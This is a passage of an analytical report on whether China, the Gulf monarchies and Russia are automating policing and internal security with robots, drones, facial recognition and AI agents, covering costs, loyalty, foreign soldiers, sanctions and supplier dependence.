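Professor Li Weiqing of the People's Public Security University led the university's government-funded study to gauge nationwide demand for police robots. His team used field data from Hangzhou to compare a robot's daily output with an officer's average workload. They found that a typical robot could patrol 80 kilometres of streets and check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times what an officer manages. The team also stressed the danger of police work, since on average more than one Chinese officer dies on the job each day.

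Distance covered and people checked measure the robots' activity, not how many crimes they solved or prevented. The rate also looks optimistic beside the traffic robots that Hangzhou uses now, which run for eight to nine hours a day according to The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. To meet Li's figures in that time, a robot would have to move at jogging pace without a break and check somebody every two and a half minutes. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Robot Dogs Quadruple Efficiency in Road Patrols!* (2025) reports a more modest claim, a fourfold gain in efficiency, from a district that patrols with 18 driverless vehicles, 15 crewed cars and two robot dogs. Neither multiple means that one machine replaces four or ten officers, because somebody still has to deal with the suspects it finds.

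Chen reports that China had a plan to put robot police in most cities by 2025. In August 2026 the maker of the Hangzhou robots counted fewer than 50 in operation, according to a Reuters report carried by the Canadian news channel CP24. Other companies' machines would add to that number, and the authorities keep most of the figures secret, but the publicly known deployments fall well short of the plan.

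Before Li's study, a law researcher had warned that Chinese law did not cover police robots and that relying on them too heavily could lead to a public "crisis of trust and rights". Lawmakers have since revised the law on minor public-order offences, effective 1 January 2026. Xinhua's *China revises public security administrative penalty law* (2025) mentions new kinds of offence and better procedures. That same January, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft revision of the 1990s Police Law. Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft revision to police law* (2026) describes new provisions on officers' duties and powers. Neither summary mentions robots, so the law probably still does not cover them. The Next Web notes that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment, so a robot may warn a cyclist but not detain him.

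The Party could change the law whenever it wanted, so this is a weak barrier. Blame may be a stronger one. The draft Police Law would require punishment for officers who exceed their powers. If an officer beats the wrong man, the government can dismiss the officer and present itself as the citizen's protector, but people are more likely to blame the government for an injury caused by a police robot it bought.

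### Cost, loyalty and control

Price alone would not stop the Party. A regular officer earns 180,000 to 200,000 yuan a year, according to China Change's *China's Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023), and a Hangzhou advertisement offered auxiliaries 150,000 yuan including benefits. The average humanoid now costs about as much as a regular officer earns in a year. A machine that could do an officer's job would soon pay for itself, at least in a rich city like Hangzhou. Auxiliaries in poorer places presumably cost much less, and informants mostly work unpaid, so no machine can cost less than they do.

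Tight budgets could slow automation. Pei argues that high technology doesn't save money, because cameras in a dusty country need constant cleaning and data networks need repairs and upgrades. He expects local governments under financial stress to cut the technology first. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* puts planned growth in total government spending at 4.4% for 2026, less than the 5.9% rise in the central security budget. The central government can therefore still afford to buy machines, but the local governments that run most of the police may struggle to pay for their upkeep.

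Recent policy has also favoured adding people. The action plan that China Change describes aimed to give every village and urban grid block a police station by the end of 2025. Chinascope, relaying the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Party, reports that Shanghai converted 5,000 auxiliaries in a pilot programme and that the government has made auxiliary policing a recognised occupation with its own pay scales. Dismissing such people would leave trained men unemployed and aggrieved at a time when Pei fears unemployment could add people to the watch lists.

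Fear of disloyalty, however, gives the Party a reason to want machines. Pei says that a dictatorship in crisis may be unable to count on its security forces, especially the army, to carry out repression. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the leadership had to find others to command them. Machines that fired on order would remove that danger. Molly Roberts, a political scientist whom Truex interviewed, thinks AI could also let a government rely less on human informants and analysts with their own interests.

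But she also cites a problem that the political scientist Eddie Yang identified. People who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for an AI system to learn from, so the system may fail in a crisis, when they suddenly speak openly. Yang's argument concerns software that censors text. A machine that had to tell protesters from bystanders might have the same problem, since its makers would have little footage of Chinese uprisings to train it on.

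The Party also insists on commanding its armed forces itself. In 2018 it put the People's Armed Police solely under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and local governments lost the power to deploy the force on their own. Giving city police armed robots would reverse that. Local officials can use an automated system for their own purposes, as they did with the health codes in Henan. Suppliers pose a related risk because private companies, rather than state agencies, build China's leading AI models, as Gunitsky points out.

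Officials can also obstruct machines that threaten them, as they did by getting the Zero Trust anti-corruption system rolled back. Gunitsky thinks it "probably worked too well", exposing more misconduct than local governments could tolerate. The rollback shows that Beijing could not, or would not, force local governments to keep a system that flagged their own staff. It does not prove that the system was accurate, since false accusations would have provoked the same resistance.

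Police officers may resist less, as long as the machines help them. Lin et al. surveyed 1,194 Chinese officers and found that they preferred a "crime-fighting" robot, which would watch, gather intelligence and assist investigations, to one for public relations. Officers who knew more about AI were more supportive. The survey did not cover robots that would take officers' jobs. If the Party ever wanted machines for the case it fears most, it could avoid a fight over those jobs by giving the machines to the People's Armed Police as a centrally commanded reserve and leaving the city police as they are.

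## Do wealth and small populations put the Gulf monarchies ahead?

The Chinese Communist Party has reason to fear that its soldiers might refuse to fire on their own people. The Gulf's ruling families reduced that danger long ago by hiring foreign soldiers. They can therefore choose between foreign recruits who already do the whole job and police machines that do only some of the surveillance and paperwork. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the money, the cameras and a small enough force to replace many of its enforcers quickly if capable machines came on the market, but it would need foreign suppliers. Its rulers also have less to fear from their own population than the king of Bahrain does, and he has less money.

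### Rich states with few citizens

The Gulf monarchies' most obvious advantage is money. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of the region's AI strategies, the seven largest Gulf state investment funds accounted for 43% of the capital deployed by state investment funds worldwide in 2025. One of them, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, put $12.9 billion into AI and digital infrastructure that year. Ten thousand humanoid robots at the current average price would cost about 2% of that sum. Baker Institute (2026) also counts cheap electricity and committed political leadership among the Gulf's advantages in AI.

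The rulers also face little organised resistance to what they buy. None of the five monarchies compared here has an elected opposition that could block a police contract. Kuwait came closest until its emir suspended parliament in 2024, and Bahrain's government dissolved the main opposition groups in 2016 and 2017. Most residents live in a few modern cities that the police already cover with cameras. Abu Dhabi has the Falcon Eye system, and Dubai's Oyoon programme uses facial recognition.

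| State | Population | Citizens' share | Armed forces | Foreigners in the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 11 million | about 10% | 63,000 | At least 70% of enlisted men, from Oman and Yemen alone |
| Saudi Arabia | 35 million | about 56% | 257,000, half of them National Guard | A smaller share than its neighbours |
| Qatar | 3.2 million | about 12% | 16,500 | Up to 85%, leaving out officers and conscripts |
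| Kuwait | 5 million | about 31% | 17,500, plus 7,000 in the National Guard and coast guard | 25–50% of the regular forces, or about 80% of the rank and file |
| Bahrain | 1.6 million | about 47% | 8,200, plus 11,000 police and other paramilitaries | Most of the rank and file |

The populations are rounded from national statistics of the mid-2020s, and the war with Iran may have driven some foreign residents away since then. The troop numbers come from recent editions of *The Military Balance*, published yearly by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. They are an imperfect guide to internal security because these armies also defend borders and most Gulf governments do not publish the size of their police. The foreign shares are older and less reliable. Most come from *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf* (Barany, 2020), which relied on more than 150 interviews with officers,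 politicians and experts in the region because Barany found no public data.

Even so, the table shows that the task would be small in most of these countries. Qatar's armed forces are about half the size of New York's police department. Saudi Arabia is the exception. It has more people than the other four combined, and its rulers depend much more on citizens.

### Soldiers from somewhere else

A country like Qatar could hardly fill its armed forces with citizens. Qatar has fewer than 400,000 of them, of whom probably fewer than 100,000 are men of military age, and most can find an easier job. Barany argues that the rulers also gain politically from hiring foreigners. Contract soldiers seldom join attempts to overthrow the government. They tend to have no social ties to the population, so the state can rely on them to act against its citizens. It can dismiss them without political consequences,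 and nobody at home protests if they die. Three of the Gulf monarchies introduced conscription between 2013 and 2017, but mainly to instil discipline and patriotism in young men, and they continued to employ foreign soldiers.

Protests in Bahrain tested the arrangement in February 2011. The Al Khalifa, a Sunni dynasty, rule a mostly Shia citizenry there, and protesters occupied a large roundabout in the capital. The government mostly sent Pakistani personnel against them, according to Barany, and the dynasty survived with help from troops sent by neighbouring monarchies. The rulers of Egypt and Tunisia fell around the same time, after their armies declined to save them. This suggests that foreign recruits will suppress protests when citizens may refuse to, although the neighbours' help makes it hard to say how much the recruits contributed to the dynasty's survival.

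Many of these men are Baloch, according to Lutfi's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain’s Regime Stability*. The Baloch are a people whose homeland lies across Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, and by some estimates they make up around 40% of the rank and file of Bahrain's army. In 1923 Bahrain asked the British to bring in a military unit from Muscat, and only found out afterwards that most of its men were Baloch. Since then, whenever the army has been short of men, its commanders have asked serving Baloch soldiers to recruit their relatives. Some of the most influential recruiters were chauffeurs, gardeners and cooks in the homes of senior officers.

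Abu Dhabi bought a force of this kind from Reflex Responses, a company set up by Erik Prince, the American founder of the security firm Blackwater. The UAE contract was worth $529 million. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that the planned battalion would have 800 foreigners, many of them Colombians, and that its possible missions included putting down internal revolts. According to the newspaper, Prince did not want Muslim recruits because he doubted they would kill other Muslims. No revolt came, and the UAE later sent Colombian soldiers to fight in Yemen instead.

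### What a machine would have to beat

Robots can't easily undercut recruits from poor countries on cost. The Prince contract worked out at about $660,000 per man, including training and equipment, but that was for an elite unit. Barany writes that ordinary contract soldiers are cheap compared with citizens. They can also climb stairs, drag a man out of a crowd and guard him overnight. A patrol robot that cannot arrest anyone adds to security costs instead of reducing them, though it makes more financial sense at a post where a guard mostly stands and watches.

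If machines did become good enough to replace security staff, a Gulf ruler could save money this way more easily than a Chinese mayor, whose dismissed auxiliaries would remain in his city. A Gulf government can send foreigners home when their contracts expire. Kuwait has already declined to renew many of these contracts.

Robots would bring only a modest gain in loyalty, because the Gulf states have already kept most people who might sympathise with a crowd out of the ranks. Foreign soldiers do bargain over pay, and robots would remove that problem. Soon after the 2011 uprising, a group of newly recruited Pakistanis in Bahrain's army organised a protest for better wages. The commanders put more than 400 of them on a flight home, according to Lutfi. Barany puts the number at 180 for what may be the same episode, in March 2013. But the dispute passed without a mutiny, and the army found replacements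 through its Baloch veterans.

Foreign guards can also become part of the local population. Many Baloch settled permanently in Manama, Bahrain's capital, and some married into Sunni Arab families. Since 2011 many have received citizenship, which Shia critics call demographic engineering. These ties give them a stake in Sunni rule, which may have made them more loyal to the dynasty than newly hired foreigners would be. They also now live among the people they may have to police.

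Machines offer a larger advantage in control. Most Pakistanis in Bahrain's security forces speak only basic Arabic, so they struggle to deal with the public. A robot with a language model can speak to residents in Arabic, Urdu or English. A command centre can also direct machines without passing orders through a chain of officers. Gulf officers are a greater danger to rulers than the lower ranks are, because nearly all officers are citizens. But several Gulf rulers have lost their thrones to relatives, as Qatar's emir did to his son in 1995. Robots would not settle a quarrel within a ruling family, and might help whichever prince held the command centre to win it.

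The richest Gulf monarchies don't have the strongest motive to automate internal security. The rulers of Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Kuwait share oil wealth widely enough among their few citizens to keep most of them content. In the UAE and Qatar nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, whom the authorities can deport if they cause trouble. Bahrain's rulers face a discontented majority and have had little oil money of their own for decades. Of the Gulf governments, Bahrain's is the most likely to want machines to put down an uprising, but it would probably have to ask a richer neighbour to pay for them.

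### Dubai's promise of a quarter

Dubai has talked about robot police for longer than almost any other city, so its forecasts are old enough to check. *Dubai to have robot cops starting May* (The Express Tribune, 2017) reports that Brigadier Abdullah Bin Sultan, director of the Dubai Police's Future Shaping Centre, said in March 2017 that the force wanted robots to make up around 25% of its strength by 2030. The force reportedly has more than 15,000 members, so a quarter would be nearly 4,000 robots. Bin Sultan also predicted that Dubai would have no unsolved crimes by 2030.

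The robot closest to police work is DPR 02, a self-driving, four-wheeled electric vehicle that Dubai Police developed with Micropolis, a local robotics company. Gulf Today (2025) reported that its first official mission would be at Global Village, a large entertainment park, in October 2025, and that it would complement human officers. An upgraded version appeared at a police conference in November 2026. *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (Ali, 2026) reports that the vehicle recognises wanted faces and number plates and can detect street fights, thefts and people carrying blades. It then alerts the operations room, and officers take over.

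This machine watches and selects, with more serious consequences than Hangzhou's traffic robots, since a match could lead to an arrest. But the description comes from an exhibition stand, and Dubai Police have not published how many vehicles are on patrol or how often they raise false alarms.

Dubai's other machines do narrower jobs. Gulf News' *Dubai Police unveil AI patrols, smart security at ISNR 2026* (2026) reports that the M01, another self-driving patrol vehicle, was exhibited at an Abu Dhabi security fair, but there is no sign yet that it patrols regularly. Police drones also fly to incidents from "Drone Box" stations and send live data to the command centre. Dubai Media Office's *Mansoor bin Mohammed reviews Dubai Police’s UASC operations* says the drones have made response times much shorter but gives no figures.

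In 2017, another brigadier promised that Dubai would have a police station without human employees by 2030. That forecast did come true early, and Dubai now has 33 such stations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dubai Police Expands 24/7 Smart Services Via Automated Police Stations*. Visitors can report crimes, apply for certificates or pay for permits there at any hour. The police still need investigating officers, who take crime reports by video link. The stations save on clerks and buildings, but they don't handle arrests or detention.

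In September 2026 Gulf News reported that Dubai Police had deployed 36 robots across policing and administration. These are "RPA robots" (robotic process automation), which are office software that carries out repetitive steps such as copying data from one form to another. They aren't physical machines, so they don't show progress towards the 25%.

With a little over three years left, published sources therefore record only one model of patrol vehicle going on duty, in unknown numbers, against a target of thousands. The police also seem to have extended their timeline. In October 2026 they published a list of ten AI opportunities for policing by 2040, including autonomous patrols and mixed teams of humans and AI, according to Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Police outline 10 emerging AI opportunities to shape policing by 2040* (2026).

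### AI agents for procurement and tax

In April 2026, the UAE's federal government set a newer and broader target of moving half of its operations to AI agents, software that carries out a series of actions by itself, within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that the government would judge ministers and directors by how quickly they adopted AI. This gives officials a strong incentive to adopt AI, and also to exaggerate how much they have adopted.

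The plan has moved faster than Dubai's robots, but it has started with office work. The first four agents handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. Three of the four are tools for existing teams, and the tax agent speeds up reviews. The first phase covers services to the public and businesses. The government also intends to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI, which suggests it wants to keep most of them.

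None of the announced agents does police work, and Dubai runs its own police force outside the federal ministries. But the plan could later matter for internal security, because the government could use agents that approve visas, licences and benefits to punish an opponent without sending an officer. For a foreign resident, a cancelled visa is close to an order to leave, though someone would still have to remove him by force if he refused.

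### American chips, Chinese robots

The UAE can build some of the machines at home. EDGE, a state-owned arms group that Abu Dhabi founded in 2019, makes drones and guided weapons. In 2023 it bought a majority of Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of unmanned ground vehicles, and in 2024 it bought a majority of Condor, a Brazilian maker of tear gas and other less-lethal weapons. Together these companies could probably produce a remote-controlled riot vehicle, though no Gulf police force is known to use one. The Gulf states would have to buy humanoids and robot dogs from China, as nearly every other country would.

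The software and computing power come mostly from the United States. In November 2025 the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and its Saudi counterpart HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each (Middle East Institute, 2026). G42 had wanted 100,000 a year, and by July 2026 it had received only a first batch, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, a giant data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky compares the foreign engineers who run such systems to a new palace guard that would answer partly to the US government.

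The US government can abruptly cut off foreign access to American AI models. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export-control directive ordering the AI company Anthropic to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The government was worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards and had no dispute with the Gulf states, but a ministry in Abu Dhabi that relied on either model would still have lost access that day.

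Access returned about two and a half weeks later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first. The interruption is the clearest recent case of vendor dependence in AI, but it would have affected a police force less than a research laboratory, because Anthropic's other models kept working and a patrol vehicle that matches number plates doesn't need the most advanced model. The risk is greater for harder tasks, such as directing hundreds of machines during a riot, which might well require a leading model.

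Suppliers could also refuse a Gulf interior ministry on their own initiative. Bove notes that Anthropic, a US company, would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and was then designated a "supply-chain risk".

A US rule of 14 July 2026 has since lifted restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE, though not to Saudi Arabia. Just Security warns that the decision may be reversed if the leadership in Washington changes. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working after a reversal, so the UAE has good reason to buy early. But they would be vulnerable to Iran, whose drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE this year. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July. More chips would also not solve the shortage of local engineers. By one estimate, only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists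 were educated there.

The UAE's strategy of November 2026 aims to run at least 90% of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure (Gokulan 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). That would help against a severed cable or an outage at a foreign cloud company, but less against an American order if the models themselves remained under American control. The first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

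Bahrain had a similar problem with soldiers in the 1970s, when Pakistan restricted recruitment in Balochistan, and it responded by hiring Baloch who lived elsewhere. The Gulf states are now trying to find alternative suppliers for AI. Abu Dhabi has invested in the French company Mistral, and one of its universities built a model called K2 Think on an open Chinese one. Once K2 Think is running on local machines, nobody can switch it off from abroad. Chips are harder to replace. To win Microsoft's investment and American chips, G42 had to give up its partnerships with Huawei, the Chinese company most able to offer an alternative. Saudi Arabia has kept Huawei in its mobile network, so it still has a second supplier.

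## Does Russia's drone industry help it automate policing, or do war and sanctions prevent it?

Russia is almost the reverse of the Gulf monarchies, since it builds armed drones by the tens of thousands and has trained thousands of soldiers to fly them, but is short of money, police officers and advanced chips. The war takes most of the drones and many of the men. At home, the only task the police have automated well is finding wanted people in Moscow, and officers still make the arrests. More than 200,000 Interior Ministry posts are empty, which gives the government a strong reason to buy police machines, but so far it has mostly tried to recruit more people.

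### Drones built to explode

Ukraine's military intelligence estimated in October 2026 that Russia was making about 10,000 long-range drones a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. About 4,000 of these were jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 were propeller-driven Geran-2s, which began as an Iranian design. The rest included reconnaissance drones and cheap decoys made of plywood and foam. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts production of jet-powered drones at only 2,000 a month. Both figures come from Ukrainian sources, which follow Russian production closely but cannot visit the factories.

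Most of the output comes from Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan, east of Moscow. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reports new production halls there, and NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* reports that the site is due to grow by more than 1,000 hectares. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked papers from the state nuclear company Rosatom, which describe a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78% by 2029. Those numbers imply an initial output of about 3,000 drones a month, half the Ukrainian estimate for attack drones, perhaps because the papers describe an earlier year. Another large plant, Kupol in the city of Izhevsk, makes a similar drone called the Garpiya.

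None of these aircraft could police a street. A Geran, for example, carries a heavy warhead hundreds of kilometres and destroys itself on arrival. The small drones that soldiers use near the front are closer to what police need, and Russia has far more of them. Vladimir Putin said the army received over 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Moscow 24's *Поставки беспилотников в ВС РФ увеличились вдвое по сравнению с 2025 годом* (2026) reports that a deputy defence minister said in July 2026 that deliveries had doubled since 2025.

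The army also trained more than 7,000 people to fly FPV (first-person view) drones in 2026, according to Kommersant's *В Минобороны заявили о подготовке 7 тыс. операторов FPV-дронов за 2026 год* (2026). FPV pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Russia set up a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2025, and the news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reports that every combined-arms formation now has drone units as well.

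Russia's ground robots are less advanced than its aerial drones. Operators drive tracked vehicles such as the Kurier by radio to carry supplies and lay mines. In March 2024 Russian troops sent several, armed with grenade launchers, towards Ukrainian positions near Avdiivka, and Ukrainian drones destroyed the vehicles.

### What police could take from the army

Piloting is the easiest military drone skill to transfer to policing. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) describes an operation in Kostiantynivka, Ukraine, in which reconnaissance crews found enemy drone teams hiding in the stairwells and basements of apartment blocks and passed the coordinates to FPV crews, who attacked. Following a suspect through a courtyard and telling a patrol car where he is requires much the same flying skills. Some police already do simpler work of this kind. Arctic.ru's *An ‘Air Patrol’ takes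 to the skies over Amur roads* (2026) reports that traffic inspectors in the Amur region, in Russia's Far East, took a course at the local university and now watch highways with a drone. Factories that mass-produce small drones for the army could also make patrol drones cheaply.

Machine vision developed for drones is only partly useful for policing. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone it had examined, could search for and select targets by itself. Such software has to distinguish a truck from a tree, but police usually need to identify individual people, and they have to account for mistakes that nobody would investigate at the front.

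Wartime experience helps least with arrest and restraint. Drone crews learn to kill from a distance, often in places that most civilians have left. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present, so machines can take prisoners. But the soldiers surrendered because they expected the machines to kill them otherwise. Police could use the same threat against a crowd only if the government were ready to kill its own citizens in a city where many people would film it.

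The Interior Ministry's academy in Volgograd has patented a quadcopter that would warn people at unauthorised rallies through a loudspeaker and could fire pepper spray at them, according to TASS's *Russia’s Interior Ministry develops police drone for crime deterrence*. It would carry at least four cartridges, enough for a handful of people. There is no sign that any police force flies it.

### More than 200,000 empty posts

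Interior Minister Vladimir Kolokoltsev put his ministry's shortage at 212,000 people in 2025, a year in which 80,000 officers left and 58,000 joined, according to The Moscow Times' 2026 article *Putin Calls for Ukraine War Veterans to Fill Russia's Police Staffing Shortages*. His earlier figures were 90,000 in 2022 and 152,000 in May 2024 (Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, *Shortage of the police in Russia is worsening*, 2025). The 2025 figure includes some civilian jobs and is roughly a fifth of the ministry's authorised strength of 938,000. In patrol units, 40% of posts are vacant, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Faces Major Police Shortage*. In November 2026 Kolokoltsev told the upper house of parliament that the problem was "very serious" and asked regional governors to top up police pay, but gave no newer total (The Moscow Times' Russian service).

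Low pay is the main cause of Russia's police shortage. Police earned an average of just over 50,000 roubles ($655) a month in 2025, while a contract soldier in Ukraine could earn more than 200,000, plus a large signing bonus. Many of the officers who left joined private security firms, according to an expert cited in *Many of 80,000 Russian Policemen who Left Their Positions in 2025* (Goble, 2026). Goble describes the belief that they went to the front as a widespread assumption. The war still hurts police recruitment, because the army and the arms factories compete for the same workers. This competition raises wages everywhere, and unemployment fell to just over 2% in 2025. Heavy overtime also drives out experienced officers. Up to 40% of those who resign now do so before pension age, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin’s Police State Increasingly a State Without Enough Police*.

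Even so, Russia has many police. The Moscow Times' *Officers Are Resigning Every Day* (2026) gives 643 Interior Ministry officers per 100,000 residents, against about 335 in the European Union and 120 in China. The Russian figure seems to include unfilled posts, since 938,000 authorised posts for about 146 million people gives almost exactly that ratio. Without the vacancies it would be about 500, still four times China's.

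The police shortage has also done little to weaken political repression, which relies mainly on other agencies, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *War Against Ukraine Leaving Russian Police State Without Enough Police*. The government therefore has more reason to automate traffic checks and street patrols than riot control. But Putin has instead told the police to hire war veterans, and the ministry plans to put civilian employees on patrol after a short course, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *While Putin is expanding the army, Russians remain unprotected against crime* (2026). Kolokoltsev said the ministry was trying to pass the money it saved on to its staff as bonuses, which leaves less to spend on automation.

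### Rosgvardia's robots guard power stations

The National Guard, or Rosgvardia, is the force that would face an uprising. Its official size is 340,000, according to OSW (2020), a Polish research institute. Putin created it in 2016 and put his former bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov, in charge. An expert quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The grey guard* (2023) thinks Putin did so because the mass protests of 2011–2012 convinced him that the worst threats were at home.

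In an article for Rosgvardia's tenth anniversary, Zolotov writes that the force is forming units to operate robotic systems and defend against them, and that its military institutes are opening robotics and drone departments. He also writes that more than 20,000 of its people go on public-order duty every day, on foot, in vehicles and in boats, but he doesn't mention robots in that work.

Most of Rosgvardia's drone work has a military purpose. Its troops shot down about 700 drones over central Russia in 2025, according to TASS's *Rosgvardia troops down some 700 enemy drones in Central Russia*. In October 2026 a serviceman showed state television a semi-automatic gun turret with built-in AI, meant to shoot down drones. In another part of the broadcast, reported by the state news site Vesti, a serviceman said that new technology sometimes fails and praised the machine-gun crew as the one thing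 that never does.

The most ambitious plan comes from Ovchinnikov, an engineer at Rosgvardia's headquarters. In *The design structure of the proposed integrated robotic security system*, Ovchinnikov (2025) proposes linking flying, ground and underwater robots to guard nuclear power stations, dams and bridges. He describes four levels of automation, from robots that depend fully on an operator to a site that guards itself with minimal human involvement. He concedes that Rosgvardia's current robots work separately and not well enough. A fenced site is much easier to automate than a street, since almost anyone inside the forbidden zone is an intruder. Still, a ruler who feared his guards might well start with such sites, and Rosgvardia guards many of them.

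### Arrests in the Moscow metro

Russia uses facial recognition for political policing in Moscow. More than 180,000 of the city's cameras feed facial recognition, according to an older count by the International Press Institute, and the metro has its own system, called Sfera. Reuters' *Face control* (2021) reports that in January 2021 police stopped the photo blogger Georgy Malets in the metro on his way to a rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and told him that a camera system had identified him.

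*How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, counts at least 454 cases in 2021 in which police detained people after a protest. Of these, 363 were connected with a single rally for Navalny on 21 April. OVD-Info attributes the increase in such detentions to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks, so cameras did not identify everyone detained.

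In 2022 the police began using the facial recognition system to detain people preventively. On 12 June, Russia Day, they used it to detain 43 people in the metro, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and officers had told all but one that biometrics had identified them, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. OVD-Info knows of at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over the practice, but Russia had already left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs.

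Police now also use the same cameras to find men for the army. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) describes reports of at least seven men detained within a month of the mobilisation that autumn. By 2025 police were using facial recognition against men who had lawfully appealed against their conscription, according to a rights group quoted in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). Police detained one 19-year-old in the metro and took him to a conscription centre that was reportedly holding about 20 others.

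The metro avoids Lian's last-mile problem because police are already close to the cameras. Passengers pass through a few narrow entrances, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) notes that police officers are on duty at every station. Flagging a man on a village road is much less useful, because the nearest patrol may be an hour away or may not exist.

Most of Russia also lacks the software. Only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI in May 2026, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. The government plans a single national platform, estimated to cost 2 billion roubles ($24 million). That is about 130 roubles (less than $2) per camera, which can hardly cover the servers needed to search all that video for faces.

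### Sanctions raise the price

Western governments have banned sales of advanced chips and many drone parts to Russia, but traders still deliver them through other countries. Ukrainian intelligence found that the V2U drone's computer came from a Chinese company and contained a chip from the American firm Nvidia. Russia also relied on China for the Garpiya drone's engines. Reuters reported in July 2025 that a Chinese trading company had shipped them labelled as cooling units. Smaller drones depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and cameras.

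Middlemen charge Russian buyers extra for the risk of evading sanctions. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while those of similar goods sold elsewhere rose by 9%. If facial recognition servers rose by as much, a fixed budget would buy a little over half as many as in 2021. The army will pay the higher price for a part it needs to win a battle, but a regional police department without enough officers to staff its patrol cars may not.

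Chinese suppliers replace Western ones more fully for motors and cameras than for advanced chips, because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips for China itself. Russia is better placed in software. The Moscow company NtechLab makes a facial recognition program, FindFace, that needs no foreign licence. But Reuters found in 2023 that several of the firms behind Moscow's facial recognition system had used chips from Nvidia or Intel. Russia therefore still depends on foreign vendors, though its dependence has shifted from American companies towards China.

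### Keeping the engineers

Because of the war, Russia also lost people who could have built such systems. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year. According to Gunitsky, the Kremlin tried to keep the rest with favours instead of threats. It deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages, exempted their companies from taxes and gave IT workers waivers from the mobilisation Putin ordered in September 2022. Gunitsky's explanation is that a government has to keep all its engineers content because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

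Money and favours have not always produced working systems. The FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, ordered a system called Pauk ("spider") from Mikord, a company in Kazan, to read the news, identify activists and forecast protests. The Insider reports that the developers could not make it work and that duty officers still write the daily summaries. The choice of contractor contributed to the failure, as Mikord had won large state contracts through ties to former officials. Emigration may also have contributed.

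### The march on Moscow

Putin has a motive to depend on fewer armed men. On 24 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group, seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armed column towards Moscow. Some aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot several down, but hardly anyone resisted on the ground. The mercenaries turned back about 200 kilometres from the capital after Belarus's president brokered a deal. Most of the security forces did not join the mutiny, but by not resisting it they might still have brought Putin down.

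Drones could be more useful against a mutiny than against a protest. An armoured column on a highway is the kind of target that Russian FPV crews destroy every week, and firing on mutineers does a government less political damage than firing on students. A few hundred loyal operators near Moscow might stop a column that thousands of hesitant soldiers would not fight. But the next mutinous general would bring his own drone pilots, because every combined-arms formation has drone units.

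Putin responded to Wagner's march with traditional coup-proofing. Within days Zolotov announced that Rosgvardia would receive heavy weapons, and his anniversary article lists tanks, self-propelled guns and anti-tank guns among its acquisitions. Those weapons need crews, so Putin depends on the loyalty of one commander and his men. Machines would not have freed him from relying on others for information either. Gunitsky notes that Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening during the march, and that a future ruler would rely on the engineers who run the software.

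### Veterans or drones

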